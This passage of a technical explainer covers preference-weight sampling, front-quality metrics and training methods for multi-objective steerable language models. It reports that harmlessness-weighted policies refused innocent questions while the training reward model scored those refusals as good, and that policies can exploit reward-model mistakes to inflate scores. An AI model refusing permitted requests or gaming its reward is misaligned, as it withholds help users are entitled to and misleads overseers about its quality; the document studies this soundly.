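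Unequal parameters also can't express every pattern of preferences. In any Dirichlet distribution, the covariance between two weights is −α_iα_j / (A²(A + 1)), which is always negative. Suppose users who care about harmlessness also tend to care about accuracy, while another group mainly wants humour. No single Dirichlet distribution can make the weights on harmlessness and accuracy rise together, but a mixture of two can. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024) use such mixtures for a different reason in *Data-Driven Preference Sampling for Pareto Front Learning*. They argue that no fixed distribution suits every front, particularly when the front is disconnected, and they adjust the mixture during training using the objective values observed so far.

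### Rounding, grids and extra corners

Rounding the draws is the smallest change to the Dirichlet recipe. Gupta and colleagues round each weight to one decimal place, which leaves 11 possible settings for two objectives. Uniform draws then select each of the nine inner settings 10% of the time and each corner 5% of the time, because only values within 0.05 of a corner round to it. Under Dir(0.5, 0.5), each corner is selected 14% of the time and the even split 6%. Rounding allows the model to be trained on exact corners, which unrounded draws almost never produce. However, Gupta and colleagues evaluated on the same 11 settings, so they didn't test any weights that were missing from the training range. With three or more objectives, an implementation also has to correct for rounded weights that don't sum to 1. For example, (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) rounds to (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which sums to 0.9.

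An even grid drops the Dirichlet distribution altogether. With steps of 1/k, the number of grid points is the binomial coefficient

C(k + M − 1, M − 1)

A grid with steps of one tenth has 11 points for two objectives, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. For a fixed step of 1/k, the number of points grows as a polynomial of degree k in the number of objectives, not exponentially as Gupta and colleagues say, but this is still fast when k is 10. Even a fine grid has few points at the corners, only 5 of the 1,001 for five objectives.

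Navon and colleagues' grid experiment gave a slightly higher hypervolume than their Dirichlet draws on the same robotics data, 0.734 against a best of 0.728. They attribute this to the change in training weights, but the test weights also changed, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether grid or Dirichlet training weights are better.

Grids are more common in testing. *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* (2023) trained on Dirichlet draws with parameters of 0.6 and tested on up to 600 grid weights. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trained single language models on up to ten objectives and needed coarser grids to keep testing manageable. Steps of 0.2 gave 21, 56 and 126 points for three, four and five objectives, and steps of 0.25 gave 715 points for ten. On grids this coarse, most points give at least one objective no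 weight. Only one of the 126 points for five objectives gives weight to all five, and no point for ten objectives gives weight to more than four. Uniform training draws nearly always give every objective some weight, so most of them fall inside the simplex, while most of these test points lie on its edges and faces.

Zhong and colleagues partly make up for this by sampling the corners with extra probability. Their method, Panacea, adds a small set of trainable directions to the model's weight matrices, including one for each objective, which it multiplies by that objective's preference weight. At a corner, the other objectives' directions are multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the answer and get no training signal from it. The extra corner samples train the remaining direction to serve its objective without the others.

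Unlike a low concentration, this rule changes how often the corners are drawn without changing how the other draws are distributed. With five objectives, if a tenth of the draws went to the corners, each corner would get one draw in 50, and the other 90% could stay uniform. The rule doesn't add draws near the edges, though, and uniform draws give a particular pair of objectives more than 0.9 of the total weight only 0.4% of the time.

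### Starting at the centre and moving outwards

Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2024), in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters*, object to random draws in any form. When a model gets one draw per batch, two consecutive draws near the same corner leave the other objective with little training, and two near opposite corners shift training abruptly from one task to the other. With two objectives, each case occurs about 23% of the time at Navon and colleagues' Dirichlet parameter of 0.2, compared with 2% under uniform sampling. The objection is weaker for Gupta and colleagues or Lee and colleagues, who draw new weights for every prompt, because each update then averages over many weightings.

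Dimitriadis and colleagues replace the draws with a fixed schedule. Every batch uses a set of evenly spaced weights, which all start at the centre of the simplex and move outwards during training. This is meant to help the network learn what the objectives share before it specialises. They report more stable training and more varied trade-offs on image tasks, but the method requires a separate pass through the network for each set of weights in the batch.

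Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, adapted the schedule for language models in a method called LambdaMix. They use one set of weights per update and cycle through four fixed starting vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and a single draw from Dir(1, 1). If a is the vector whose turn it is, the weights at update s are

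w_m = (a_m + 10⁻⁸)^(s/0.3S) / Σ_j (a_j + 10⁻⁸)^(s/0.3S)

with S = 500 updates in total. At the start the exponent is zero, so every vector gives (0.5, 0.5). At update 150 the exponent is 1 and the weights equal a. After that they overshoot it. A vector of (0.8, 0.2) would give a first weight of 0.67 at update 75, 0.80 at update 150, 0.94 at update 300 and 0.99 at the end.

The two corner vectors move much faster, because raising 10⁻⁸ to even a small power gives a small number. Their larger weight passes 0.9 by update 18 and 0.99 by update 38, less than a tenth of the way through training. The (0.5, 0.5) vector never moves. LambdaMix therefore spends most of its training on both corners, the centre and one other setting that drifts outwards.

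The schedule provides far less variety than a Dirichlet distribution would, but it was enough for two objectives. When Karouzos and Aletras tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model at 11 settings for helpfulness and harmlessness, ten of the settings were not dominated by any other. The schedule doesn't fully explain this result, because LambdaMix also trains a separate adapter (a small set of added parameters) for each objective and blends the adapters in proportion to the preference weights. Intermediate settings are therefore partly interpolations by construction, unlike those of a model that receives the preference weights only in its prompt.

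## How the quality of an approximated front is judged

Sweeping the weights gives a list of points, one for each setting on the grid. Comparing two lists requires checking separately whether the returns are high, whether the points are well spread out, and whether each point suits the weights that produced it. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, and no common measure covers all three.

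The three-answer example provides simple test cases. Answer A scores (1, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness, B scores (0.4, 0.4) and C scores (0, 1). The table gives the returns of four imaginary models at three settings, with helpfulness first in every pair.

| Model | Weights (0, 1) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| Switch | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
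| Coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Backwards | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 1) |

The steered model refuses, compromises or answers fully, depending on the weights. The switch never compromises. The coin toss ignores the weights and gives A or C at random. The backwards model swaps the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness.

In the formulas below, J(w_n) is the list of returns a model gets when given the weights w_n, and a sweep runs from w₀ to w_N.

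### Hypervolume and its reference point

The most common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region that the points dominate. Each point dominates a box that stretches from the point down to a reference point r, which the researcher chooses. Hypervolume is the total volume of these boxes, with overlaps counted once:

HV = volume( [r, J(w₀)] ∪ … ∪ [r, J(w_N)] )

With two objectives it is an area, which one can work out by cutting the region into vertical strips. For the steered model with r at (−0.1, −0.1):

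- Between helpfulness −0.1 and 0, point C sets the height, so the area is 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11.
- Between 0 and 0.4, point B sets the height, so the area is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.
- Between 0.4 and 1, point A sets the height, so the area is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

The hypervolume is 0.37. Hypervolume has two attractions: it doesn't require the true front, and a front whose points dominate all of another's never gets the smaller value. When neither front dominates the other, though, the ranking can depend on r:

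| Reference point | Steered | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| (−1, −1) | 3.16 | 2.25 |

With the reference point r at (0, 0), A and C add no area because each scores zero on one objective, and the coin toss scores higher than the steered model. Moving r away from the front by only 0.1 puts the steered model ahead, and moving it further gives the extreme points more weight.

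Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing r. Lee and colleagues set r on each objective to the lowest score that any method reached at any weights, minus a tenth of the range. This gives the extreme points some area, but r then depends on which methods are in the comparison, so adding a very poor method can change how the others rank. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared scalarisation rules in two grid-world games and took their reference points from a discussion on GitHub.

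Karouzos and Aletras fix the reference point r in advance, at a score of −9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is stable, but r is so far from the actual scores that one good point covers most of the area. On the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.874 (after rescaling), and its point at equal weights alone accounts for 0.787 of that. A control version trained only at equal weights still reached 0.820, although sweeping its weights moved helpfulness by 0.12 and harmlessness by 0.17, compared with 1.93 and 1.98 for LambdaMix.

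Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which weights produced which point. The backwards model therefore gets 0.37, the same as the steered one.

### Distance from a reference front

Inverted generational distance (IGD) compares the points with a reference front Z, ideally the true one. For each point z in Z, one finds the nearest point that the model reached, then averages the distances:

IGD = (1/|Z|) Σ_{z∈Z} min_n ‖z − J(w_n)‖

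A lower IGD is better, and an IGD of zero means that the model reached every point in Z. Because the IGD is an average over Z, missing a stretch of the front raises it even if every point the model reached lies exactly on the front.

Shah and Jeewa note that IGD works only when the true front is known. They could use it for Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which a submarine trades treasure against time, but not for Four-Room, whose front is unknown. Hypervolume alone was not very informative in Deep Sea Treasure because all the algorithms reached similar values, including one based on the weighted sum, which cannot find the points in the hollow part of that game's front (see "Why a weighted sum can miss parts of the front").

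Language models are in the same position as Four-Room. Jiang and colleagues report IGD for their games but not for their language-model test. Using an estimated front as Z can make better models look worse. Suppose Z consists of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). A model that beats each of these points by 0.2 on both objectives has an IGD of 0.28, while a model that falls 0.1 short of each point on both objectives has an IGD of 0.14.

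### Even spacing

Spacing measures start from the distances between neighbouring points in the sweep, d_n = ‖J(w_{n+1}) − J(w_n)‖. Jiang and colleagues use two of them:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the d_n / mean of the d_n

gap ratio = largest d_n / smallest d_n

Perfectly even spacing gives a coefficient of 0 and a gap ratio of 1. Five points with gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 between them have a coefficient of 1.04 and a gap ratio of 7.

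Spacing can differ a lot between fronts that score about equally well on other measures. In Fishwood, a game that trades fishing against collecting wood, the fronts from the five methods that Jiang and colleagues tested had hypervolumes of 0.239 or 0.240 and IGDs between 0.0090 and 0.0096. The coefficients of variation for their spacing ranged from 0.03 to 0.36.

Neither spacing measure accounts for where the points are. Evenly spaced points can lie well off the front (see "Why evenly spread weights give unevenly spread trade-offs"), and shrinking a front to a hundredth of its length leaves both values unchanged. Shah and Jeewa use a related measure, sparsity, which is low for dense points and high for spread-out ones. It is hard to interpret alone because a high value can mean either a diverse front or one with holes.

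Distances also depend on the units. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and harmlessness from 0 to 1, differences in helpfulness determine almost every distance in both IGD and the spacing measures. Rescaling an axis doesn't change hypervolume rankings as long as the reference point r is rescaled with it, because every method's hypervolume is multiplied by the same factor.

The gap ratio is particularly noisy because it uses only the longest and shortest gaps. In the language-model test by Jiang and colleagues, which scored batches of 64 prompts, their own method had an average gap ratio of 2.93 with a standard deviation of 5.35. They attribute this to a few unusually short or long gaps. The coefficient of variation was steadier, with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

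### Returns at the requested weights

Three other measures do take account of which weights produced each point. They use the scalarised return at the weights that the model received, s_n = w_n · J(w_n):

average scalarised return = (s₀ + … + s_N) / (N + 1)

worst-served return = smallest s_n

best-to-worst gap = largest s_n − smallest s_n

Lee and colleagues call the average "inner product", and Karouzos and Aletras call it "alignment". The backwards model averages 0.13, compared with 0.80 for the steered one, so it is easy to detect with this measure.

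However, a high return at one end of the sweep can make up for a low one elsewhere in the average. When Lee and colleagues tested summarisation, their reimplementation of Panacea had the highest average scalarised return of the five methods they measured, but also the lowest hypervolume, the lowest worst-served return and the largest gap. The average can also be higher for a model that never compromises, such as the switch. It averages 0.83, slightly more than the steered model, because at equal weights a full answer totals 0.5 and the guarded answer only 0.4. Someone who wants every answer to be a compromise would still prefer the steered model.

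The best-to-worst gap is the easiest of the three to misread, because even a perfect model has one. In the three-answer example, the highest possible scalarised return is 1 at either corner but only 0.5 at equal weights. A model that does as well as possible at every setting therefore has a gap of 0.5, while the coin toss has a gap of zero. Lee and colleagues warn that a model can get a small gap by ignoring the weights, and advise reading the gap together with the worst-served return and the front itself.

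Adding the worst-served return doesn't solve the problem. The coin toss gets 0.5 on it, which is the best that any model can do. This holds beyond the example. If policies can be mixed at random, the minimax theorem gives

min_w max_π w · J(π) = max_π min_w w · J(π)

The left side is the worst-served return of a model that responds perfectly to every choice of weights, and the right side is that of the best fixed policy. They are equal, so a high worst-served return and a small gap together are not evidence that a model can be steered. The average scalarised return is more useful here because the coin toss scores only 0.50 on it.

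### Span, reversals and counts

Some measures look directly at how the returns move when the weights change.

- **Span.** The span on objective m is its highest return in the sweep minus its lowest, max_n J_m(w_n) − min_n J_m(w_n).
- **Reversals.** A reversal on objective m is a step between neighbouring settings where its weight w_m goes up but its return J_m goes down.
- **Non-dominated points.** This is the number of distinct points in the sweep that no other point from the same model dominates.

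A wide span is useful only if the extra range contains good trade-offs. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, Karouzos and Aletras tested task arithmetic, which adds two separately trained experts' parameter changes in independently chosen amounts. Task arithmetic had the widest span on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but one of its 25 combinations dominated the other 24. In their test of maths problems with formatting rules, a method that routes between separately trained adapters had an accuracy span of 0.77 on the 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.48 for LambdaMix. The routing method still had a lower hypervolume, 0.82 against 0.89, because its extra range extended towards lower accuracy.

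A front with a small span isn't necessarily a failure. Lee and colleagues paired a summary-quality score with a faithfulness score that hardly conflicted with it. Their conditioned policy gave nearly the same answers at every weight setting, but even policies trained separately for each weight spread out only slightly.

Counting reversals captures the direction of each change but not its size, so a model whose scores never change has none. When Karouzos and Aletras tested models on rewriting forum comments to hide personal details, the 9-billion-parameter model with weights in its prompt had no reversals on the privacy score, but that score moved by only 0.009 over the whole sweep, which is one comment out of 111. A model that ignores the weights but whose scores vary randomly should have about five reversals in ten steps. On Olmo 3 7B, three of the four conditioned methods that Karouzos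 and Aletras compared with LambdaMix had exactly five on helpfulness and five on harmlessness.

Counting non-dominated points compares a model's points only with each other. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, LambdaMix and a merging method called TIES each had 10 non-dominated points out of 11 for helpfulness and harmlessness, but LambdaMix had a point that dominated each of the TIES points.

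Here are the measures for the four imaginary models, using the formulas above:

| Measure | Steered | Switch | Coin toss | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, r = (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| Average scalarised return | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Worst-served return | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best-to-worst gap | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
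| Span on each objective | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversals on both objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Non-dominated points | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

On every row, at least one other model matches or beats the steered model, and the steered model's best-to-worst gap is the largest of the four. Hypervolume and average scalarised return are more informative together than either is alone, because the switch has a much lower hypervolume than the steered model, while the coin toss and the backwards model have much lower averages.

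### Per-weight policies as a stand-in for the true front

Because the true front is unknown, researchers usually use per-weight policies in its place, and Lee and colleagues treat theirs as an ideal. These policies also give a better way to check whether a model follows the weights. At each setting, one can subtract the conditioned policy's scalarised return from the per-weight policy's. Unlike the best-to-worst gap, this shortfall accounts for what is achievable at each setting. In the three-answer example, the coin toss falls short by 0.5 at both corners and by nothing at equal weights, so it no longer scores well.

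Lee and colleagues point out that the largest shortfall on the grid is only a lower bound on the true one. The conditioned policy may do worse at weights between the grid points, and the per-weight policies may themselves be below the optimum, since each comes from a limited training run. The conditioned policy matched or beat the per-weight policies, and it could not have beaten any that were optimal at their own weights. This suggests that sharing one model loses little performance at that training budget, but it doesn't show that either method has reached the front.

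The usual plots leave out the KL penalty, which can also distort the comparison if some models have drifted further from the reference model than others. Jiang and colleagues calculated their language-model results with and without the penalty. The values changed slightly, but the ranking of the three methods stayed the same.

### What an 11-point sweep can hide

A sweep in steps of one tenth can miss sudden changes. In the three-answer example with β = 0.05, moving the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the helpfulness return from 0.49 to 0.97, so the sweep has no points in nearly half of the range. A line drawn through the points would suggest smooth trade-offs that nobody has tested. Coverage is thinner with three objectives, where Lee and colleagues tested 13 of the 66 settings on a grid of tenths.

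Methods in the same table may also have different numbers of points. Karouzos and Aletras tested 5 specialist models, 11 settings for most other methods and 25 combinations for task arithmetic. Adding a point never lowers the hypervolume, so methods with more points have an advantage. Random variation increases this advantage, because each extra point is another chance of a lucky score.

That variation can be about as large as the difference between neighbouring settings. The maths test used 300 problems, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. LambdaMix's accuracy on the 9-billion-parameter model varied by 29 points across all settings, or about 2.9 per step. Using the same problems at every setting cancels some of the noise, but a single reversal or dominated point is still weak evidence. Repeating the training, as Lee and colleagues did with five random seeds,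 helps show which differences are reliable.

Each point is also an average over prompts, which may not describe the result on any single prompt. Karouzos and Aletras show LambdaMix's answers to a question about manipulation techniques in marketing. As the weight on helpfulness rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the helpfulness score rises from 4.7 to 5.7 to 8.0, but the harmlessness score falls from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rises to 7.8. For this question, putting all the weight on helpfulness scored higher on both objectives than equal weights did. The same model's averages had no harmlessness reversals.

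### Scoring with models that training didn't use

None of these measures tests whether the scores themselves are accurate. If the sweep uses the same reward models as training, a policy can improve every measure by exploiting the reward models' mistakes. Tasks with checkable answers partly avoid this problem. In the maths test, for example, a program checks the final number and the formatting rules, but there is no such check for helpfulness and harmlessness.

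One remedy is to score the same answers again with different reward models. Lee and colleagues did this in October 2026 for every method in their helpfulness and harmlessness comparison. Their own method stayed ahead on both datasets. Rewards-in-Context, which writes a target score for each objective into the prompt and learns from examples labelled with their scores, fell well behind the methods based on reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues think it had learned to reproduce the original reward models' scores rather than the qualities behind them.

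The new scores also revealed a flaw in the original harmlessness reward for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When most of the weight was on harmlessness, policies refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals positively, while the new one scored them negatively. With the new scores, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both objectives. Needless refusals had therefore looked like good trade-offs in the original plots, and no measure calculated from the same scores could have revealed the problem. A likely cause is that Anthropic's harmlessness data came from people trying to provoke the model, so the reward model had few examples from which to learn that refusing can be wrong.

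According to Lee and colleagues, BeaverTails doesn't have this problem and is the cleaner test, because its prompts really are harmful and refusing is the right response. However, it cannot show whether a model refuses too much, so both kinds of prompt are necessary. The second set of reward models also makes its own mistakes, and it may share some with the first if both were trained on similar data.

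Gupta and colleagues instead used a general-purpose language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, as the judge. It compared 1,000 responses from their method, MO-ODPO, with responses from each alternative, at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). To guard against a preference for the first response, it judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. To win on a prompt, a method had to be better on one objective and at least tie on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 percentage points higher than those of the alternatives, in line with the reward-model results.

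The judge's comparisons are useful support because the judge played no part in training. But each comparison covered one objective at the weights that favoured it, so a model could do well by being very helpful at one setting and very cautious at the other, without offering good compromises. For summaries, the judge also assessed conciseness, whereas training rewarded factual consistency with the source. Gupta and colleagues report that this reward tends to be higher for shorter summaries, but a short summary can still be inaccurate.

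## Training one model on randomly drawn weights

A conditioned policy receives the preference weights w along with the prompt x, and gives each answer y a probability π_θ(y | x, w), where θ stands for the model's parameters. Leaving out the KL penalty for now, training maximises the scalarised return averaged over the Dirichlet draws:

max_θ E_{w ∼ Dir(α)} [ w₁J₁(π_θ(· | w)) + … + w_M J_M(π_θ(· | w)) ]

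Training uses the weights twice, as an input that can change the model's answers and as multipliers that determine which answers earn a high reward.

### Why one average should give a whole front

The average is a single number, so it isn't obvious that maximising it produces a good policy at every setting of the weights. Three premises are enough:

1. One model can be optimal everywhere. Some parameters θ\* give the highest achievable scalarised return at every w.
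2. The distribution covers the simplex, so every region of it has a positive probability.
3. Training finds parameters that maximise the average.

Let V\*(w) be the highest achievable scalarised return at w. No model can exceed V\*(w) at any w, so no model's average return over the sampled weights can exceed the average of V\*. Some model can reach that limit (premise 1), and the trained model does (premise 3). Its shortfall from V\*(w) is never negative and averages zero, so it must be zero everywhere except perhaps on a set of weights with zero probability. Such a set contains no whole region of weights (premise 2), and if the returns change continuously with w, there are no exceptions. When all weights are positive, a Pareto-optimal policy achieves the highest scalarised return, so changing the weights moves the model along the front.

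This argument does not depend on α. A model that is optimal at every w maximises the average under Dir(0.5, 0.5), Dir(5, 5) and Dir(8, 2), as Lee and colleagues also point out. If changing α changes a model's scalarised returns, at least one premise does not hold.

Zhong and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for Panacea. They assume that the model can reach the maximum at every w and that, for any fixed w, its parameters can represent every probability distribution over answers. The second assumption lets policies mix answers freely, so the front has no hollow parts that a weighted sum would miss. They conclude that the model recovers the entire front "for almost every preference". They also call both assumptions easy to satisfy, which is generous. Lee and colleagues describe free mixing as an idealisation for any single set of parameters, and Ren and colleagues state their own version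 only for a model with enough capacity and a smooth, convex front.

"Recovers the entire front" is also an overstatement. In the three-answer example, the switch model gives either a full answer or a refusal, never a compromise. It has the highest possible scalarised return at every w, so it maximises the average for every α. But its sweep contains only two points, while the front for policies that can randomise is the whole line between them. This happens because of a tie at equal weights. The KL penalty breaks the tie, but optimality at every w still doesn't guarantee well-spread points.

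### A model that ignores its weights

Suppose the model gives the same answers whatever w is. Its returns are then constants, and only the weights remain to average:

E[ w₁J₁ + … + w_M J_M ] = μ₁J₁ + … + μ_M J_M, where μ_m = α_m / (α₁ + … + α_M)

The training objective therefore depends only on the mean weights. When the Dirichlet parameters are equal, each mean weight is 1/M at any concentration, so every setting in the sweep gives the same point. In the three-answer example with β = 0.25, that point is (0.475, 0.475), the result calculated earlier for equal weights. Dir(8, 2), which has mean weights of (0.8, 0.2), also gives only one point, (0.84, 0.13).

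How strongly training discourages a model from ignoring its preference weights depends on the distribution they are drawn from. Without the KL penalty, the best conditioned policy in the example earns an average reward of 0.82 under Dir(0.5, 0.5), 0.75 under Dir(1, 1) and 0.62 under Dir(5, 5). A model that ignores its weights earns at most 0.5 in all three cases. Under Dir(5, 5), that is 80% of the best policy's reward, so learning to use the weights adds little.

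Real models can also partly ignore their weights, and Lee and colleagues show that this makes the KL penalty stronger than it looks. An expert trained only on objective m tilts the reference model by exp(r_m/β). A model that ignores its weights tilts it by only exp(μ_m r_m/β) for that objective, where μ_m is the objective's mean weight. If all M objectives have equal mean weights, the penalty is effectively M times as strong, and dividing β by M restores the expert's tilt. This correction is exact only if the model ignores its weights completely, but Lee and colleagues still applied it, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 on HH-RLHF and to 0.067 on BeaverTails. The fronts improved, which is consistent with their model only partly using its weights. However, they also raised the target for total KL divergence, which may account for some of the gain.

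### What goes wrong when a premise fails

If one model can't be optimal everywhere, it has to do worse at some weights to do better at others, and α determines which ones. Suppose a change to the model raises the scalarised return by g for most draws but lowers it by l in a region with probability ε. The average goes up whenever

(1 − ε) g > ε l

Lee and colleagues prove the case where g and l are equal, in which the average favours the change for any ε below one half. Unequal values make the effect of α clearer. Take two objectives and let the region be the two ends of the simplex, where one weight exceeds 0.9. A gain of 0.01 elsewhere then outweighs any loss at the ends up to:

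| Distribution | Probability of the ends | Largest loss that a gain of 0.01 outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| Dir(0.5, 0.5) | 0.41 | 0.014 |
| Dir(1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dir(5, 5) | 0.0018 | 5.6 |

Imperfect optimisation has a similar effect, because a small average shortfall can hide a large one wherever draws are rare.

Coverage looks like the safest premise, since every Dirichlet distribution has a positive density throughout the interior of the simplex. But a finite run draws finitely many weights and practically never draws an exact corner, so the model has to generalise. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give a bound for a closely related problem. Their policy receives a risk level, which is the fraction of worst answers that training should improve. If the policy is within ε of the best achievable value at every level on a training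 grid, its shortfall at any level in between is at most

ε + 2Lh

where h is the largest gap between neighbouring levels and L limits how fast the values can change.

For two objectives with returns between 0 and 1, the best scalarised return changes by at most 1 as w₁ goes from 0 to 1. If the model's scalarised return is equally smooth, L is 1 and a grid in steps of 0.1 gives a bound of ε + 0.2. This bound is loose for the three-answer example, where the best return is only between 0.5 and 1. The smoothness assumption rules out a model that answers well at the weights it was trained on but erratically between them.

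### COS-DPO: weighting losses on existing preference pairs

The methods differ mainly in how the model receives the weights and what data it learns from. COS-DPO, by Ren and colleagues, needs no new answers during training. Each step draws w from Dir(α), gives it to the model as an input, and updates the model to reduce the weighted sum of DPO-style losses described earlier.

The accompanying text describes one draw per epoch (a full pass through the data), while the algorithm draws new weights at every step. The difference affects coverage because, with one draw per epoch, a ten-epoch run would train on only ten settings. For language models, Ren and colleagues turn the weights into a mask over a short learned prefix, which leaves the model's architecture unchanged.

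COS-DPO also lets a user change the KL penalty after training. The loss depends on the model's scores s only through β(s − s₀), where s₀ are the starting model's scores. Multiplying β by c and dividing s − s₀ by c leaves the loss as it was, so if s is optimal for β, the optimal scores for cβ are

(1 − 1/c) s₀ + (1/c) s

With c = 2, this is the average of the starting and trained scores. With c = 0.5, the result is twice as far from the starting scores as the trained scores are. A user could therefore choose both a trade-off and a distance from the starting model without retraining. The identity is exact only for a model that has fully minimised the loss, and a language model's scores still have to be converted into probabilities that sum to 1.

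### MO-ODPO: weights in the prompt and labels from fresh answers

MO-ODPO, by Gupta and colleagues, writes new answers throughout training. For each prompt:

1. Draw w from the Dirichlet distribution, round it, and put it before the prompt in a short instruction such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
2. Sample two answers from the current model and score them with every reward model. The reward models receive only the original prompt, so the requested weights cannot affect an answer's individual scores.
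3. Label the pair by weighted sum, as described earlier, and take a DPO step with the weights still in the prompt.

Gupta and colleagues trained two of Google's small PaLM 2 models, XS and the smaller XXS. On Anthropic-HH (also known as HH-RLHF), the rewards were helpfulness and harmlessness. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise, they were summary quality and factual consistency with the post. The researchers gave every method in the comparison roughly the same amount of compute. The methods included rewarded soups, a prompt-conditioned policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and Rewards-in-Context.

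MO-ODPO's front dominated the fronts of these three methods on both datasets and with both models. A version of rewarded soups with experts trained by online DPO scored higher on each single objective, but its trade-offs between objectives were worse. In one example from Anthropic-HH, the user asks how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. At weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the MO-ODPO policy advised against it and listed the risks, while the policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning suggested writing a fake CV. With the weights reversed, both policies refused.

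Gupta and colleagues also compared a single model trained with MO-ODPO to five specialists, each trained with online DPO at a fixed weighting. The specialists took 2.5 times as much compute in total, but the single model performed about as well, so sharing one model across weightings caused little visible loss in performance.

The size of MO-ODPO's lead is uncertain, partly because each result comes from a single run. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted 0.002 per token to penalise long answers, MO-ODPO stayed ahead but the fronts moved much closer together, so part of its advantage came from greater length. On TL;DR, the spread of the front was small after one epoch and grew considerably with further training.

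### An attempt at reproduction that stayed collapsed

Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO in October 2026 on LLaMA-2-7B, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and keeps the model's existing parameters frozen. They kept MO-ODPO's loss, pair construction and prompt template, and rescaled the rewards to roughly 0–1 as the original did. They tried three learning rates, three Dirichlet concentrations and two values of β, and chose the settings using separate validation data.

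The fronts stayed collapsed on BeaverTails, both for harmlessness against helpfulness and for humour against helpfulness. Training for four epochs moved them slightly towards higher rewards but did not spread them out.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the starting model may not have been steerable enough. MO-ODPO's labels depend on the weights only if the sampled answers already trade one objective against the other. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Putting the weights in the starting model's prompt barely changed its answers, and a policy trained on a different pair of objectives covered a range four to five times as wide. Gupta and colleagues, in contrast, started from instruction-tuned models, which may have responded to the weights from the beginning.

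But the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models ordered only 26% of pairs the same way, which complicates this explanation. If that holds for two answers to the same prompt, the label depended on the weights in most pairs. Their own conditioned policy, trained with PPO, also started from LLaMA-2-7B with the weights in the prompt, and it produced a wide front. An unresponsive starting model is therefore not enough to cause a collapse, though it may be enough when the training signal contains only the order of two answers.

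Mismatched reward scales can also keep the label from changing. Lee and colleagues rescaled the rewards, so unequal ranges shouldn't cause this problem, but the gaps between typical answers may still be larger on one reward than on another. If one answer leads by 0.3 on helpfulness and trails by 0.05 on harmlessness, the label changes only when the weight on helpfulness falls below about 0.14, so most of the simplex gives the same label.

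The original work also trained for longer, used a larger model and updated all of the model's parameters. Lee and colleagues cite these differences to support their view that the starting model's steerability matters most, but each could also matter on its own. The evidence for longer training is mixed. Gupta and colleagues trained for two epochs and Lee and colleagues for up to four. The original may still have used more prompts, because HH-RLHF has 161,000 training examples in Lee and colleagues' version and BeaverTails has only 30,000. Model size is a less convincing explanation, because the smaller PaLM 2 XXS also produced a strong front. Nobody has tested whether updating all the parameters makes the difference.

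Lee and colleagues reasonably attribute the collapse to their setup rather than to MO-ODPO. Even so, the two papers rank the training methods in opposite orders. With weights in the prompt, online DPO produced the more steerable model on PaLM 2, while reinforcement learning did so on LLaMA-2-7B, so neither method is reliably better.

### Conditional Language Policy and Panacea: weights in the parameters

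A model that receives preference weights as text has to learn what the numbers mean. Using the weights to set some of the model's parameters ensures that different weights give a different network. In their work on risk levels, Liu and colleagues found that setting parameters this way was more reliable than putting the risk level in the prompt.

Conditional Language Policy, from 2024, keeps a separate copy of some or all parameters for each objective and combines the copies in proportion to the preference weights. It resembles rewarded soups, except that it also combines the copies during training. According to Gupta and colleagues, it samples weights and optimises several objectives in the same step, so the intermediate models are trained directly. Sharing some parameters between objectives saves memory with similar performance, and adding the weights to the prompt as well can improve steerability.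 Gupta and colleagues object that using the method takes extra resources, because users with different weights need different combinations of parameters. Someone who always uses the same weights needs to combine the copies only once.

Panacea adds far fewer parameters. For each weight matrix W₀ in the original network, it uses

W = W₀ + U diag(σ₁, …, σ_k, s w₁, …, s w_M) Vᵀ

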